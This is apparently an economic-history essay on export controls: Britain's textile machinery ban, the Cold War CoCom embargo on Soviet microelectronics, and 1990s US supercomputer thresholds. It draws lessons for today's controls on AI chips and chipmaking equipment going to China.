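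Most of this evidence comes from people who wanted the ban repealed, so they had reason to make it look unenforceable. According to Hansard, Charles Hindley, the member for Ashton, countered in 1843 that the government could stop the illegal exports by making machine-makers register what they built, since workmen and neighbours always knew when an order was for export. Parliament repealed the ban within weeks without trying this. Still, Jeremy used the government's own files and reached a conclusion about enforcement similar to that of the ban's opponents.

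### From Arkwright's patent to a working American mill

A foreign buyer could have the machine without knowing how to use it. Two jennies were running in Philadelphia within five years of Hargreaves's 1770 patent, according to *Path Dependence and the Origins of Cotton Textile Manufacturing in New England* (Rosenbloom, 2002). But the jenny needed skilled spinners, who were scarce in America. Merchants in Beverly, Massachusetts, founded a cotton factory in 1787, put an English weaver in charge, and received a state subsidy and a tax exemption. The factory still lost money and closed within a few years.

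Arkwright's water frame suited America better because children could tend it. In 1787 British customs officials foiled the American Tench Coxe's plan to smuggle out its design, but he obtained models by other means within a year. In Providence, Rhode Island, the merchants William Almy and Moses Brown bought several machines based on Arkwright's designs but could not get most of them to work, and no written account explained how to build and run them. In 1789 they found Samuel Slater, an English immigrant who knew the machines at first hand. By 1790 they had gone into partnership with him to set up the first water-powered spinning mill in the United States, with a workforce of ten children and one adult supervisor.

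That was 21 years after Arkwright patented the water frame. Continental Europe got its first water frame after ten years, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Rosenbloom cites. The jenny took four years to reach the Continent and the mule took twenty. James Watt's steam engine, which the textile laws did not cover, took three. The jenny therefore spread almost as fast as a machine that anyone could export, and the longer delays for the water frame and the mule may be due as much to the difficulty of the machines as to the law.

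The emigration ban probably did more than the machinery ban to delay the American water frame, since Almy and Brown already had machines and were looking for someone like Slater. The War of Independence must also account for some of the 21 years. *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, a later paper by Jeremy, finds that the spread of cotton technology between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on migrant artisans. Britain lifted its ban on artisans emigrating in 1824, nineteen years before it lifted the ban on exporting machinery.

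### When British cloth stopped arriving

Slater's success did not make American mills competitive. In 1807 they had 8,000 spindles, against millions in Britain, and the cloth made in New England was worth about 8 per cent as much as the cloth imported from Britain. Rosenbloom attributes this to scarce labour, expensive capital and a scattered market rather than to ignorance of British methods, about which Americans were by then well informed.

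American textile manufacturing grew after the United States itself cut off trade with Britain. In December 1807 Congress banned trade with Britain and France in response to attacks on American ships, and war with Britain followed in 1812. Cloth became more expensive in the United States, while raw cotton, which planters could no longer export, became cheaper. Only five textile firms incorporated in New England and the Mid-Atlantic states from 1800 to 1807, but 105 did so in 1814 alone. Many closed when British cloth returned after the war, but the survivors successfully lobbied for tariffs.

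*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) uses a similar episode in France to measure the effects of trade protection. British goods still reached the French Empire during Napoleon's blockade, but by longer and costlier routes. The cost of trade with Britain rose much more in the north, which had been close to British ports, than in the south. The north therefore gained far more protection from British competition, for reasons unrelated to how promising its cotton industry was. Juhász found that better-protected regions expanded mechanised spinning more than the others.

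Regions that had gained spinning capacity because of the blockade still had more mechanised spinning long after it ended. They also had higher industrial output per head until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. An earlier version of the paper, Juhász (2014), reports that in 1850 France and Belgium, which had both been inside the blockade, had larger cotton-spinning industries than continental countries that had been outside it.

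The British machinery ban applied to every French region alike, so comparing regions does not measure the ban's effect. The comparison does show that French spinners could expand a great deal while the ban was in force, as long as something kept British yarn out. It also supports the argument that withholding a finished product helps the follower's own producers. Juhász is cautious about applying the result today. She told the American Economic Association (2017) that multinational companies now move technology and people across borders much more easily, so followers may catch up faster. Chip controls are partly an attempt to stop that movement.

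### What the ban was worth by 1843

Cotton manufacturers had once been the ban's main defenders. They feared that foreign orders would make machines more expensive at home, and that foreigners would soon copy whatever they bought. They pointed to Scotland, which had at first ordered all its spinning machinery from Lancashire and then learned to make its own. Many also thought it unfair to lose their advantage in machinery while the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, kept food and therefore labour expensive in Britain. Flax spinners defended the ban longest. One of them, a Mr Herdman of Belfast, objected to supplying France and Belgium with better machines while they were raising tariffs on British yarn.

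Machine-makers answered that they were the only manufacturers whom the law forbade to sell their product abroad. In August 1843 William Gladstone, by then President of the Board of Trade, took up their case with some arithmetic, which Hansard reports. Before anyone made machines abroad, foreigners had depended on smugglers and paid about 50 per cent more than British manufacturers. Now that Belgium made machines of equal quality, they paid 20 to 30 per cent more. If Britain lifted the ban, they would still have to pay for carriage and import duty, so they would save only 5 to 10 per cent. The ban's own supporters had reckoned that machinery made up at most 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods. The ban therefore raised a foreign competitor's costs by

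5 to 10 per cent × 5 per cent = 0.25 to 0.5 per cent of the value of the goods

By the same method, the earlier 50 per cent premium amounted to 2.5 per cent. At either premium, the ban worked like a small tax on foreign cloth, and that tax shrank as foreigners learned to make the machines.

Gladstone's average does not show how trades differed. In 1841 Tennent described a new linen-yarn mill at Ghent that cost £8 per spindle, at least 60 per cent more than the £4 10s to £5 that a better mill would have cost in Belfast. Britain had never licensed exports of flax machinery as it had cotton machinery, and foreigners were further behind in making it. The ban still had some value to flax spinners, which explains why they opposed repeal after most cotton spinners had stopped caring.

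Britain gained this small benefit but lost trade in machines. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. Gladstone blamed the ban for creating this competitor, an early example of denial encouraging imitation. He had some evidence, because when Britain began to license more exports, workshops in Zurich gave up making cotton machinery and Belgian machine-makers complained that British firms were displacing them. If so, the ban had been shielding its targets from British competition, and some of the imitation it provoked did not survive once British firms could sell again.

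The Commons backed repeal by 96 votes to 18. Richard Cobden, the leading free trader, said that a few years earlier the manufacturers would have united against it.

### Britain's lead after repeal

If access to British machines had been holding other countries back, they should have gained on Britain faster after 1843. For two decades the United States did not. Rosenbloom gives the number of cotton spindles in each country:

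| Year | Britain (millions) | United States (millions) | US as share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 3.3 | 0.002 | 0.06% |
| 1820 | 8.4 | 0.22 | 2.6% |
| 1840 | 15.3 | 2.4 | 15.7% |
| 1860 | 30.4 | 5.4 | 17.8% |
| 1884 | 41.8 | 14.1 | 33.8% |

The American share rose by 13 percentage points between 1820 and 1840, while the ban was in force and American tariffs were high. It rose by only two points in the next twenty years, most of them after repeal. It climbed quickly again after 1865, more than twenty years after the ban ended. Britain's absolute lead grew from about 13 million spindles in 1840 to 25 million in 1860, and was about 28 million in 1884.

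The technical gap closed much sooner than the gap in spindle counts, which measure the size of an industry. Americans and Britons developed the power loom roughly in parallel, and the Boston Manufacturing Company was weaving with its own design by 1815. Americans then led in ring spinning, a continuous method that needed less skill than the mule, and British machine-makers borrowed from them in the second half of the nineteenth century. British mills mostly kept the mule because they had plenty of skilled spinners, a choice Rosenbloom considers sensible for the time. Britain thus lost its technical lead partly to a method that Americans had developed for their own conditions, which no export ban could have prevented.

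Most of the world did not catch up, although anyone could now buy British machines. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, offer one explanation, which is that people could not read about how to use the machines in their own language. From library catalogues they estimate that in 1870, 84 per cent of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Just 71 were in Arabic. Japan was little better off until its government commissioned technical dictionaries and paid for translations on a large scale. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese did.

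At about the same time, between 1883 and 1896, manufactures' share of Japan's exports tripled to about 60 per cent. To test whether the books were responsible, Juhász and colleagues measured how much each industry stood to gain from British technology by comparing the wording of its technical manuals with that of British patents. In Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared only after the translations, and on average it did not appear in regions without such books.

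The authors conclude that written knowledge may have been necessary for industrialisation, but not sufficient. Their case depends heavily on timing in one country, and anything else that began to help the same industries in the 1880s would produce a similar result. But the cotton trade clearly shows the difference between buying a machine and using it well. Japan had no modern mills in 1870, and by 1910 its mills produced 96 to 98 per cent as much per unit of capital as British ones. Chinese mills produced 66 to 79 per cent as much.

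## Soviet microelectronics under the Western embargo, 1949–1994

The Cold War embargo on the Soviet Union began with better prospects than Britain's textile ban. Britain had to enforce its ban alone, whereas nearly every country that could make advanced electronics took part in the embargo. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and dual-use technology (which has both civilian and military applications) from the Soviet bloc. The members came to include Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen, and the committee disbanded in 1994. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (September 2025), the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno recount this history and argue from it that controls on China will weaken too.

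### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no founding treaty, because some governments did not want to advertise that they were discriminating against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could keep an item off the list or block another member's request to sell a listed one. Each government issued licences and pursued smugglers under its own law, and the committee had no power over a government that did this badly.

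A member country that wanted an exception to the embargo had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. In the 1960s the list of restricted items was short and the system worked reasonably well. During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions rose to thousands a year, and the United States itself requested many of them. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, and these machines probably helped improve the guidance of Soviet missiles.

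In 1976 a Defense Department panel under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that the lists covered the wrong things. The Bucy Report, as it became known, stated that "Technology is not science and it is not products" and defined technology as the know-how required to design and manufacture a product. Learning how to manufacture a computer lets a country make thousands, which buying one does not. The Defense Department then drew up a Military Critical Technologies List, organised into about fifteen broad fields. In terms of Krugman's model, the panel wanted to slow the rate of imitation instead of denying one product after another.

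Controls on know-how were hard to limit, because the same process can make chips for a calculator or a missile. The panel even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers, because their widespread use would improve the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets to exploit advanced technology. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controls for personal computers sold in shops all over the world.

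### Copying American chips

Zelenograd, a new city near Moscow, was the centre of Soviet electronics. Asia Times (2022) traces its role to a 1962 proposal by Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, American engineers from the Rosenberg spy ring who had defected. Nikita Khrushchev adopted it to catch up with the United States in small computers and integrated circuits.

Soviet engineers designed some chips of their own, but copying a proven product was less risky. At a research institute called NII-35, they set out to reproduce the SN51x family, which Texas Instruments had announced in October 1961. They aimed to copy the whole production process as well as the circuit, and pilot production took from 1962 to 1965, according to CPU Shack (2025), a website on the history of processors. Two decades later, most Soviet chips were still based on Western designs. One processor was a modified version of Intel's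 8080A, and its Soviet part number included the American one, according to a US government paper that Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, enclosed with his *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985).

Soviet engineers copying Western chips needed samples, and to produce the copies in quantity they needed the right machines. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire foreign technology, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 agents were doing this work worldwide, including some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 at the embassy in Tokyo. The commission that oversaw weapons production sent them lists of what to acquire, including an American machine for testing memory chips, for which it set aside 4.5 million roubles. Soviet agencies obtained one and copied its design concepts, which saved several hundred man-years of work. Dummy companies and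 smugglers brought in much of the rest. According to the paper that Gates circulated, more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment were acquired between the early 1970s and the early 1980s.

CoCom members also supplied equipment openly. France sold Poland a complete production line for integrated circuits, according to the CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974). CIA director William Casey wrote in the agency's *Technology for Peace* (1984) that the Soviets had equipped Zelenograd "literally from scratch, with Western technology".

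Most Soviet requests were for hardware, and American analysts concluded in the 1985 paper that protecting dual-use products was as important as protecting know-how. This partly contradicts the Bucy Report, which gave priority to know-how. But the two positions are close when the product is a chipmaking machine, because the buyer also gets part of the manufacturing process.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

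American estimates of the Soviet lag vary widely, mostly because they compare different things. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) compared the year American firms mastered a computer with the year Soviet factories were due to produce a copy. It also compared output, and found that the Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970 and the United States made 16,000.

Chip output was harder to count because the CIA knew almost nothing about factory yields. In 1974 it added up figures for individual factories and estimated that the Soviet Union had made 45 million integrated circuits of the main type in 1972. It suspected that only a fraction worked, because the estimated output far exceeded any known need. Workers reportedly had to strip three new computers for parts to get one that ran properly.

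The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) uses the clearest method, comparing the dates on which American and Soviet makers first delivered equivalent civilian products. The Defense Department drew on the Farewell documents, which an engineer in Directorate T had passed to the West. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) reports a later CIA estimate for the whole semiconductor industry. In 1978, Maurice Mountain gave a figure for the lead that export controls had contributed to, but he was judging his own programme, having directed the Defense Department's controls.

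| Estimate | What it compared | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1971 | American mastery of a computer (1964) and the planned Soviet copy (1975) | 11 years |
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics, with controls as one cause of the lead | 2–5 years |
| Defense Department, 1985 | Microelectronics in general | 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, 4–6 in the mid-1980s |
| CIA, March 1985 | First deliveries of equivalent civilian products | Memory chips 3–5 years, microprocessors 4–6, mainframe computers 7–8 |
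| CIA, 1986 | The semiconductor industry as a whole | 8–9 years |

The two lowest figures for the mid-1980s are probably compatible with the 1986 figure of 8–9 years. In March 1985, CIA analysts had warned that counting volume and quality would add several years to the lag measured by first deliveries, and about four years for mainframes. First deliveries show roughly when a priority customer such as the military could get a few machines, while the longer lag is a better guide to when ordinary factories could get many.

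The reported narrowing since the mid-1970s also calls for some caution, because Casey and the Defense Department were publicly arguing for tighter enforcement and had reason to stress Soviet gains. But a secret National Intelligence Estimate, now in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, also found that the Soviets had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key technologies. It put the general lag in military technology at about five years, and up to 15 in some areas of computing. The analysts writing in March 1985 expected the lag in computers to grow slightly over the rest of the decade.

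### Why access did not bring parity

A copyist can start only once the original exists, and by the time the copy is in production the leader has moved on. The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, writes that the Soviet strategy of copying "condemned them to backwardness". The CIA's list of copied American processors fits this account, with Soviet versions appearing four to seven years after the originals. The Soviet Union eventually made each of these chips but remained behind the frontier. Better equipment could shorten the delay, which may be why the gap narrowed after the mid-1970s, but it could not eliminate the delay.

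The capacity of memory chips quadrupled about every three years, so a lag of only three to five years left the newest Soviet chip with between a quarter and a tenth of the capacity of the newest Western or Japanese one. American and Japanese factories were already producing 256-kilobit chips in 1985, but the CIA expected the Soviets to begin only in the late 1980s.

Making a few good chips was much easier than making many. CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR* attributes the Soviet firm's trouble with one new chip, the 565RU7, to very low yields. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to mass production, which quickly exposes the steps that ruin chips. Soviet factories made too few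 chips to learn at the same rate.

Soviet factory managers had little reason to adopt new processes, because planners judged them by quotas and a new process could disrupt production for months. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already solved, and design institutes sometimes delivered products that factories could not make without a redesign. Poor materials also limited production. A Japanese company built the Soviets a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an early way of storing data on magnetically coated wires, and handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The plant could make 180 million bits in eighteen months, but in its first eighteen months it made fewer than eight million because Soviet base metals were so poor. The Japanese company had meanwhile stopped making this kind of memory.

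The same weakness appeared outside electronics, in other industries that used Western equipment. The economist Philip Hanson found that imports of chemical plant left Soviet managers dependent on foreign suppliers. One group of managers made British exporters expand the instruction "open valve A" to specify that the operator should use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise. According to a 1975 survey cited in The Foreign Service Journal, 85 per cent of design offices were still copying drawings by hand years after Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers.

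### How much the embargo contributed

Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, because it helped delay their development. The CIA was more doubtful in 1986, judging that export controls were only "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor lag and giving more weight to bad production and management. A 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that most observers believed Western technology helped the Soviet military but disagreed about how much.

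Yerevan and the chemical plants support the sceptics by showing that Soviet industry could do badly even with the supplier's help, but they leave open how far behind it would have been without an embargo. A country with poor suppliers of its own may gain more than others from buying foreign machines and materials, and so lose more under an embargo. The CIA expected that a complete factory or detailed production know-how from abroad would let the Soviets narrow a particular gap, at least temporarily.

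Some evidence also suggests that the Soviets did not get everything they wanted. In the early 1980s their agencies met only about a third of more than 3,500 requests a year for Western hardware and documents. American analysts took this as a sign that export controls, counterintelligence and companies' own security had some effect, though the figure does not show how much each contributed. Moscow also lobbied hard against the controls, which suggests that it found them harmful.

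Civilians bore much of the burden of whatever the embargo added to the Soviet lag. The CIA believed that the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority, low-volume military projects, and that shortages would instead hold back industry and economic growth. Weapons designers could sometimes avoid delays by using stolen designs. By Soviet estimates, documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of development. The embargo was therefore more effective at keeping computers scarce than at denying the Soviets particular military capabilities.

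### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In CoCom's most famous failure, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling equipment, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. American investigators established the link after analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987. The equipment had cost $17 million. Estimates of the damage reached $30 billion, but The Foreign Service Journal notes that this figure rested largely on the exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet.

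Toshiba had at first refused to sell, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were supplying similar machines. France later defended those sales by saying the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that the committee "did not work very well". Because several countries made comparable machines, France's lapse gave Toshiba both a competitor and an excuse to sell.

### Whether controls on China will weaken in the same way

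Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons. First, controls grow until they are hard to enforce. Second, the target obtains the technology anyway, and China is better than the Soviet Union at using it. Third, disputes among allies will be worse now, because CoCom's members often quarrelled even though conditions then were more favourable for cooperation.

Their first lesson, that the lists grow, is right. Washington added to the China controls in 2023 and again in December 2024, when it listed high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. Some growth is necessary, because a fixed list loses its value in Krugman's model. But adding goods that anyone could buy, such as personal computers, hurt CoCom. It strained relations with allies and took up officials' time while denying the Soviets very little.

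CoCom's record is better evidence that enforcement depends on politics than that it must weaken with time. Its members granted thousands of exceptions in the 1970s, largely as a political choice, and enforcement became stricter once détente ended. In late 1983 and early 1984, West German and Swedish customs officers seized several advanced American computers and 30 tons of related equipment on their way to the Soviet Union, though CIA director William Casey admitted that much larger quantities had got through.

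The comparison between the Soviet Union and China as targets is more persuasive. Soviet firms sold mostly to planners and to other countries in the bloc, whereas Chinese firms compete for customers around the world. China has about 80 per cent of world exports of solar cells and a similar share of the supply of lithium-ion batteries, and in both industries its companies adopted foreign technology and improved on it. Its record in logic chips is weaker, but still far better than the Soviet one. Allies also have more to lose, because China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade. No committee like CoCom now makes the allies act at the same time, and when Washington announced controls before its partners did, Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile lithography machines.

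The best reply to Lind and Mastanduno is that the technology has changed too. They concede that the United States and its close allies hold most of the advanced technology, as they did during the Cold War. But Soviet buyers could often switch between Western suppliers, as they did for milling machines, whereas only ASML sells EUV machines. Smugglers could also ship a furnace or a chip tester in pieces, while the most advanced lithography machines need the maker's engineers to install and maintain them.

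Chips have become harder to copy, as Gilli and Gilli argue weapons have. The paper that Gates circulated in 1985 predicted that copying would take longer and the Soviet lag would grow, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master more complex processing steps. Today's chips have billions of transistors. Chinese firms could buy the equipment to make solar cells and batteries on the open market, so those products are weak evidence about chips.

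This reply is stronger for machines than for chip designs, because Chinese companies design their own processors and do not need to trace anyone else's circuits. Concentration also has a drawback for the countries that impose controls, since they have fewer governments to persuade but depend more on each one. CoCom survived French sales of milling machines, but a Dutch decision to sell EUV machines to China would end the chokepoint in lithography.

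## American limits on supercomputer exports in the 1990s

In the 1980s only a few companies, in the United States and Japan, made supercomputers. They sold them directly to customers, often for tens of millions of dollars, and sent their own staff to install and service them. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used such a machine during the Cold War. But between 1991 and 2002 Washington raised the performance threshold for export restrictions almost a thousandfold. American firms still had a technical lead, but they had begun to build fast computers from mass-produced parts, and nobody could keep track of where all of these went.

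### How the threshold worked and how fast it rose

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to regulate exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which they listed by name. A foreign buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance of the machine or allow software to record its use. In June 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a speed threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). MTOPS is an estimate of speed based on hardware alone, mainly the number of operations the processors can perform and the length of the numbers they handle.

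From January 1996 the limit also depended on the destination, as the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for Western Europe or Japan (tier 1), but for most of Latin America and South-East Asia (tier 2) they needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. The limits were lower for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and until 2000 they were lower still for military buyers there. Countries such as Iran and North Korea (tier 4) could buy almost nothing.

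The table gives the general definition of a supercomputer up to 1994 and the tier 3 limits after that. The figures come from Goodman and colleagues, McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), and the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002).

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 |
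| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Over the whole period the limit rose from 195 to 190,000, a factor of about 974 in ten years and seven months. That is 91 per cent a year, or a doubling every 13 months. But the government left the civilian limit at 7,000 for three and a half years, then raised it 27-fold in two and a half, doubling it about every six months. Some of the later increase therefore made up for the earlier delay.

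### How ordinary parts replaced supercomputers

By the mid-1990s, developing and manufacturing a fast processor cost billions of dollars, and only the markets for personal computers and workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) were large enough to recover that cost. Processors for these markets improved so fast that by 1995 a workstation with one processor matched or beat a single-processor Cray supercomputer of the late 1980s. Supercomputer makers started to buy the same chips. Cray's T3D, for example, used a workstation processor from Digital Equipment Corporation. In Vernon's terms, the processor had become a standardised product, and supercomputers were now built by assembling many of them.

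Workstation makers also began putting several processors into one machine, and within three years the performance of such systems had risen about a hundredfold. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor model for $128,000 and the full version, with 18 processors, for $1.2 million. These systems were hard to control because a buyer could order a small machine that needed no special licence and add processor boards later without telling the manufacturer. Dealers sold many of these computers, so the manufacturer might not know who the buyer was.

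The other route was clustering, which means connecting many separate computers and dividing a problem among them. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective. By then the fastest mass-market processor alone was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, at least twice the threshold for a supercomputer in 1994.

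A cluster was not always a good substitute, however. Its network was 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine, in both how much data it carried and how long each message took. This mattered a great deal for weather prediction, where the processors constantly need one another's results, but hardly at all for problems that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that building a cluster was easier than running one, because without the vendor's software people had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. The government never settled how much these drawbacks mattered. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful machine, while the State Department argued that clustering had made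 effective control impossible.

India obtained a Cray for its weather bureau in 1986, but under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by these conditions and by the price of foreign machines, Indian engineers built their own supercomputers from processors on open sale. Their Param 8600 of 1992 was the first supercomputer from a developing country, and India later exported Param machines to Germany, Canada and Russia, among others. India had responded to denial by imitating the assembly of supercomputers, but it still could not make the processors.

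Almost all the important processors came from American companies or their foreign licensees, and Goodman and colleagues found that Russian, Chinese and Indian computers had fallen behind the best Western ones that anyone could buy. The controls lost much of their value even though few countries had learned to make processors and the American lead had, if anything, grown. The product-cycle theory explains why processors became cheap and standard, but not the loss of control, which came from the number of processors American firms sold.

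### Testing whether a control is still justified

Goodman and colleagues wanted the government to base its threshold on evidence instead of arguments with industry. They reasoned that a control needs three things: an important military use that requires fast computers, a hostile country able to pursue that use, and computers whose sale the government can actually restrict. If any of these is missing, the control has no purpose or cannot work.

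The third condition gives what they call the lower bound of controllability. A government cannot deny a performance level that the target can reach with its own computers, or with foreign ones too common to track. So

lower bound = the greater of (fastest uncontrollable computer, fastest computer available in the target countries)

Whether a computer is "uncontrollable" is a matter of judgement. A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap in its basic version, easy to upgrade and sold through dealers. Control also gets harder as the number of machines grows, but companies' estimates of how many they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable two years after its first sale, by which time a second-hand market had usually developed.

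The upper bound comes from military uses. For each use, the study tried to identify the slowest computer that could do the job. Once the lower bound passes that minimum, the control no longer prevents that use. A threshold is therefore justified only if it is at or above the lower bound and some important use still needs a computer faster than the threshold.

In 1995 they found two groups of uses that qualified. One, at 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, included the development of acoustic sensors and the processing of certain radar images. The other, at 10,000 to 15,000, included military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts. Combining these with their forecasts of the lower bound gives the following result:

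| Year | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Uses still out of reach | Thresholds that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | Both groups | 4,200 to 7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | Both groups | 4,800 to 7,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | Part of the first, all of the second | 7,600 to 10,000 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | Neither | None, unless new uses appear |

In 1996 the government chose a threshold of 7,000 for civilian buyers. This was reasonable when it took effect but out of date about a year later. It stayed until 1999, although Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least every twelve months. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was below the lower bound from the start.

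They found that most military research needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so the control no longer affected it. This research included the basic work of designing a nuclear weapon, one of the main reasons for the controls. But the last row of the table leaves out new uses that could appear as computers improved. Their 1998 follow-up with Patrick Homer, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find a use that was extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and still dependent on computers that the government could control.

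The test depends on the quality of its inputs. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) faulted the 1995 study for lacking evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and for not examining how particular countries would use them. The second criticism is fair, though the 1998 report itself says that requests to the government for this information yielded little. On whether the machines could be controlled, later events mostly supported the study. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration announced in 1998 that computers above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997, as predicted, but the bureau had an interest in saying so because it had relaxed its rules on the basis of the study.

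The single number, MTOPS, was a weaker part of the method because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not reflect how fast the processor could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that it could misstate the relative performance of real machines by a factor of two, which is wider than the whole range of thresholds that passed the test in 1995. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor to CoCom, adopted a different measure based on the calculations used in scientific work.

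### Foreign availability

The older way to decide whether to keep an export control is to assess foreign availability. Officials ask whether buyers can get an item of comparable quality outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. A 1997 law required the president, when raising the computer threshold, to address foreign availability, the military uses of the computers no longer controlled, and their effect on national security.

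The government did little to check its case for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. In a December 2001 report to Congress, the president named ten companies, half of them wholly or partly foreign, that would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten in 2002 and found that only Unisys, an American company, was making one. Some of the others saw no market for such a powerful machine or had no software for it. The Commerce Department had carried out no formal assessment, and its officials said industry had made its case informally. The new limit allowed countries such as China to buy computers that, according to GAO, they had found difficult to build themselves.

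A careful assessment of foreign availability would have caught this mistake but missed the larger problem. Such an assessment covers suppliers outside the leader's control, but most of the computing power that escaped control in the 1990s came from American processors that buyers acquired legally and combined themselves.

In *Rethinking Export Controls*, written for the Wilson Center, the political scientist Mark Dallas argues more broadly that relying on foreign availability or market share assumes a simple supply chain, in which one firm sells a finished product to another and the buyer has no other way to reach its goal. In advanced technology, the target may be able to redesign its product or reach the same goal by a different route, so a high American market share can be a "mirage" chokepoint. Clusters, for example, let a buyer do without a supercomputer even if no foreign firm sold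 one.

Dallas also points out that firms such as chip foundries and design-software companies exchange knowledge without selling each other anything, and he wants officials to study these ties as well as lists of products. This is sensible, though it helps an official less than the Stanford test does in deciding where to set a limit. Such ties can also make a chokepoint stronger than market share suggests, because a new foundry that buys the right machines still lacks its rival's years of joint work with the software firms.

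Keeping a control that fails these tests also hurts American companies. *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, notes that computer makers in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan gained market share while export rules held back American ones.

### Whether AI chips will follow

The American rules on AI chips also rely on performance limits, which become outdated in the same way. Each new generation brings more products above a fixed limit, until it covers goods that the government never meant to control. Goodman and colleagues observed that the computing power needed for a given task also tends to fall as programmers find better methods, and this is true of AI too.

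The parallel with AI is even more obvious for clustering. Training a large AI model already requires dividing the work among thousands of processors, so a buyer with weaker chips can try to compensate by using more of them. The network is again the difficulty, because the processors exchange data constantly during training and sit idle when the connection is slow.

The supply of parts is different now, however. An Indian laboratory in the 1990s could choose among processors from half a dozen companies, which made them by the million for other customers. Nearly all leading AI processors now come from one foundry, TSMC. A government can therefore restrict production for a Chinese customer before any chips exist, which is easier than tracking finished chips through dealers. This can fail too, as when Huawei used shell companies to order from TSMC, but the government still has mainly one manufacturer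 to monitor.

Weaker AI processors may also be scarce. A buyer whose processors are a quarter as fast as the best needs at least four times as many to do the same work, and more if they spend time waiting for data from the network. Each also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which only a few suppliers provide. Clustering got around the supercomputer controls because every component was an ordinary commercial good, but clustering AI processors can increase demand for other components that are themselves chokepoints.

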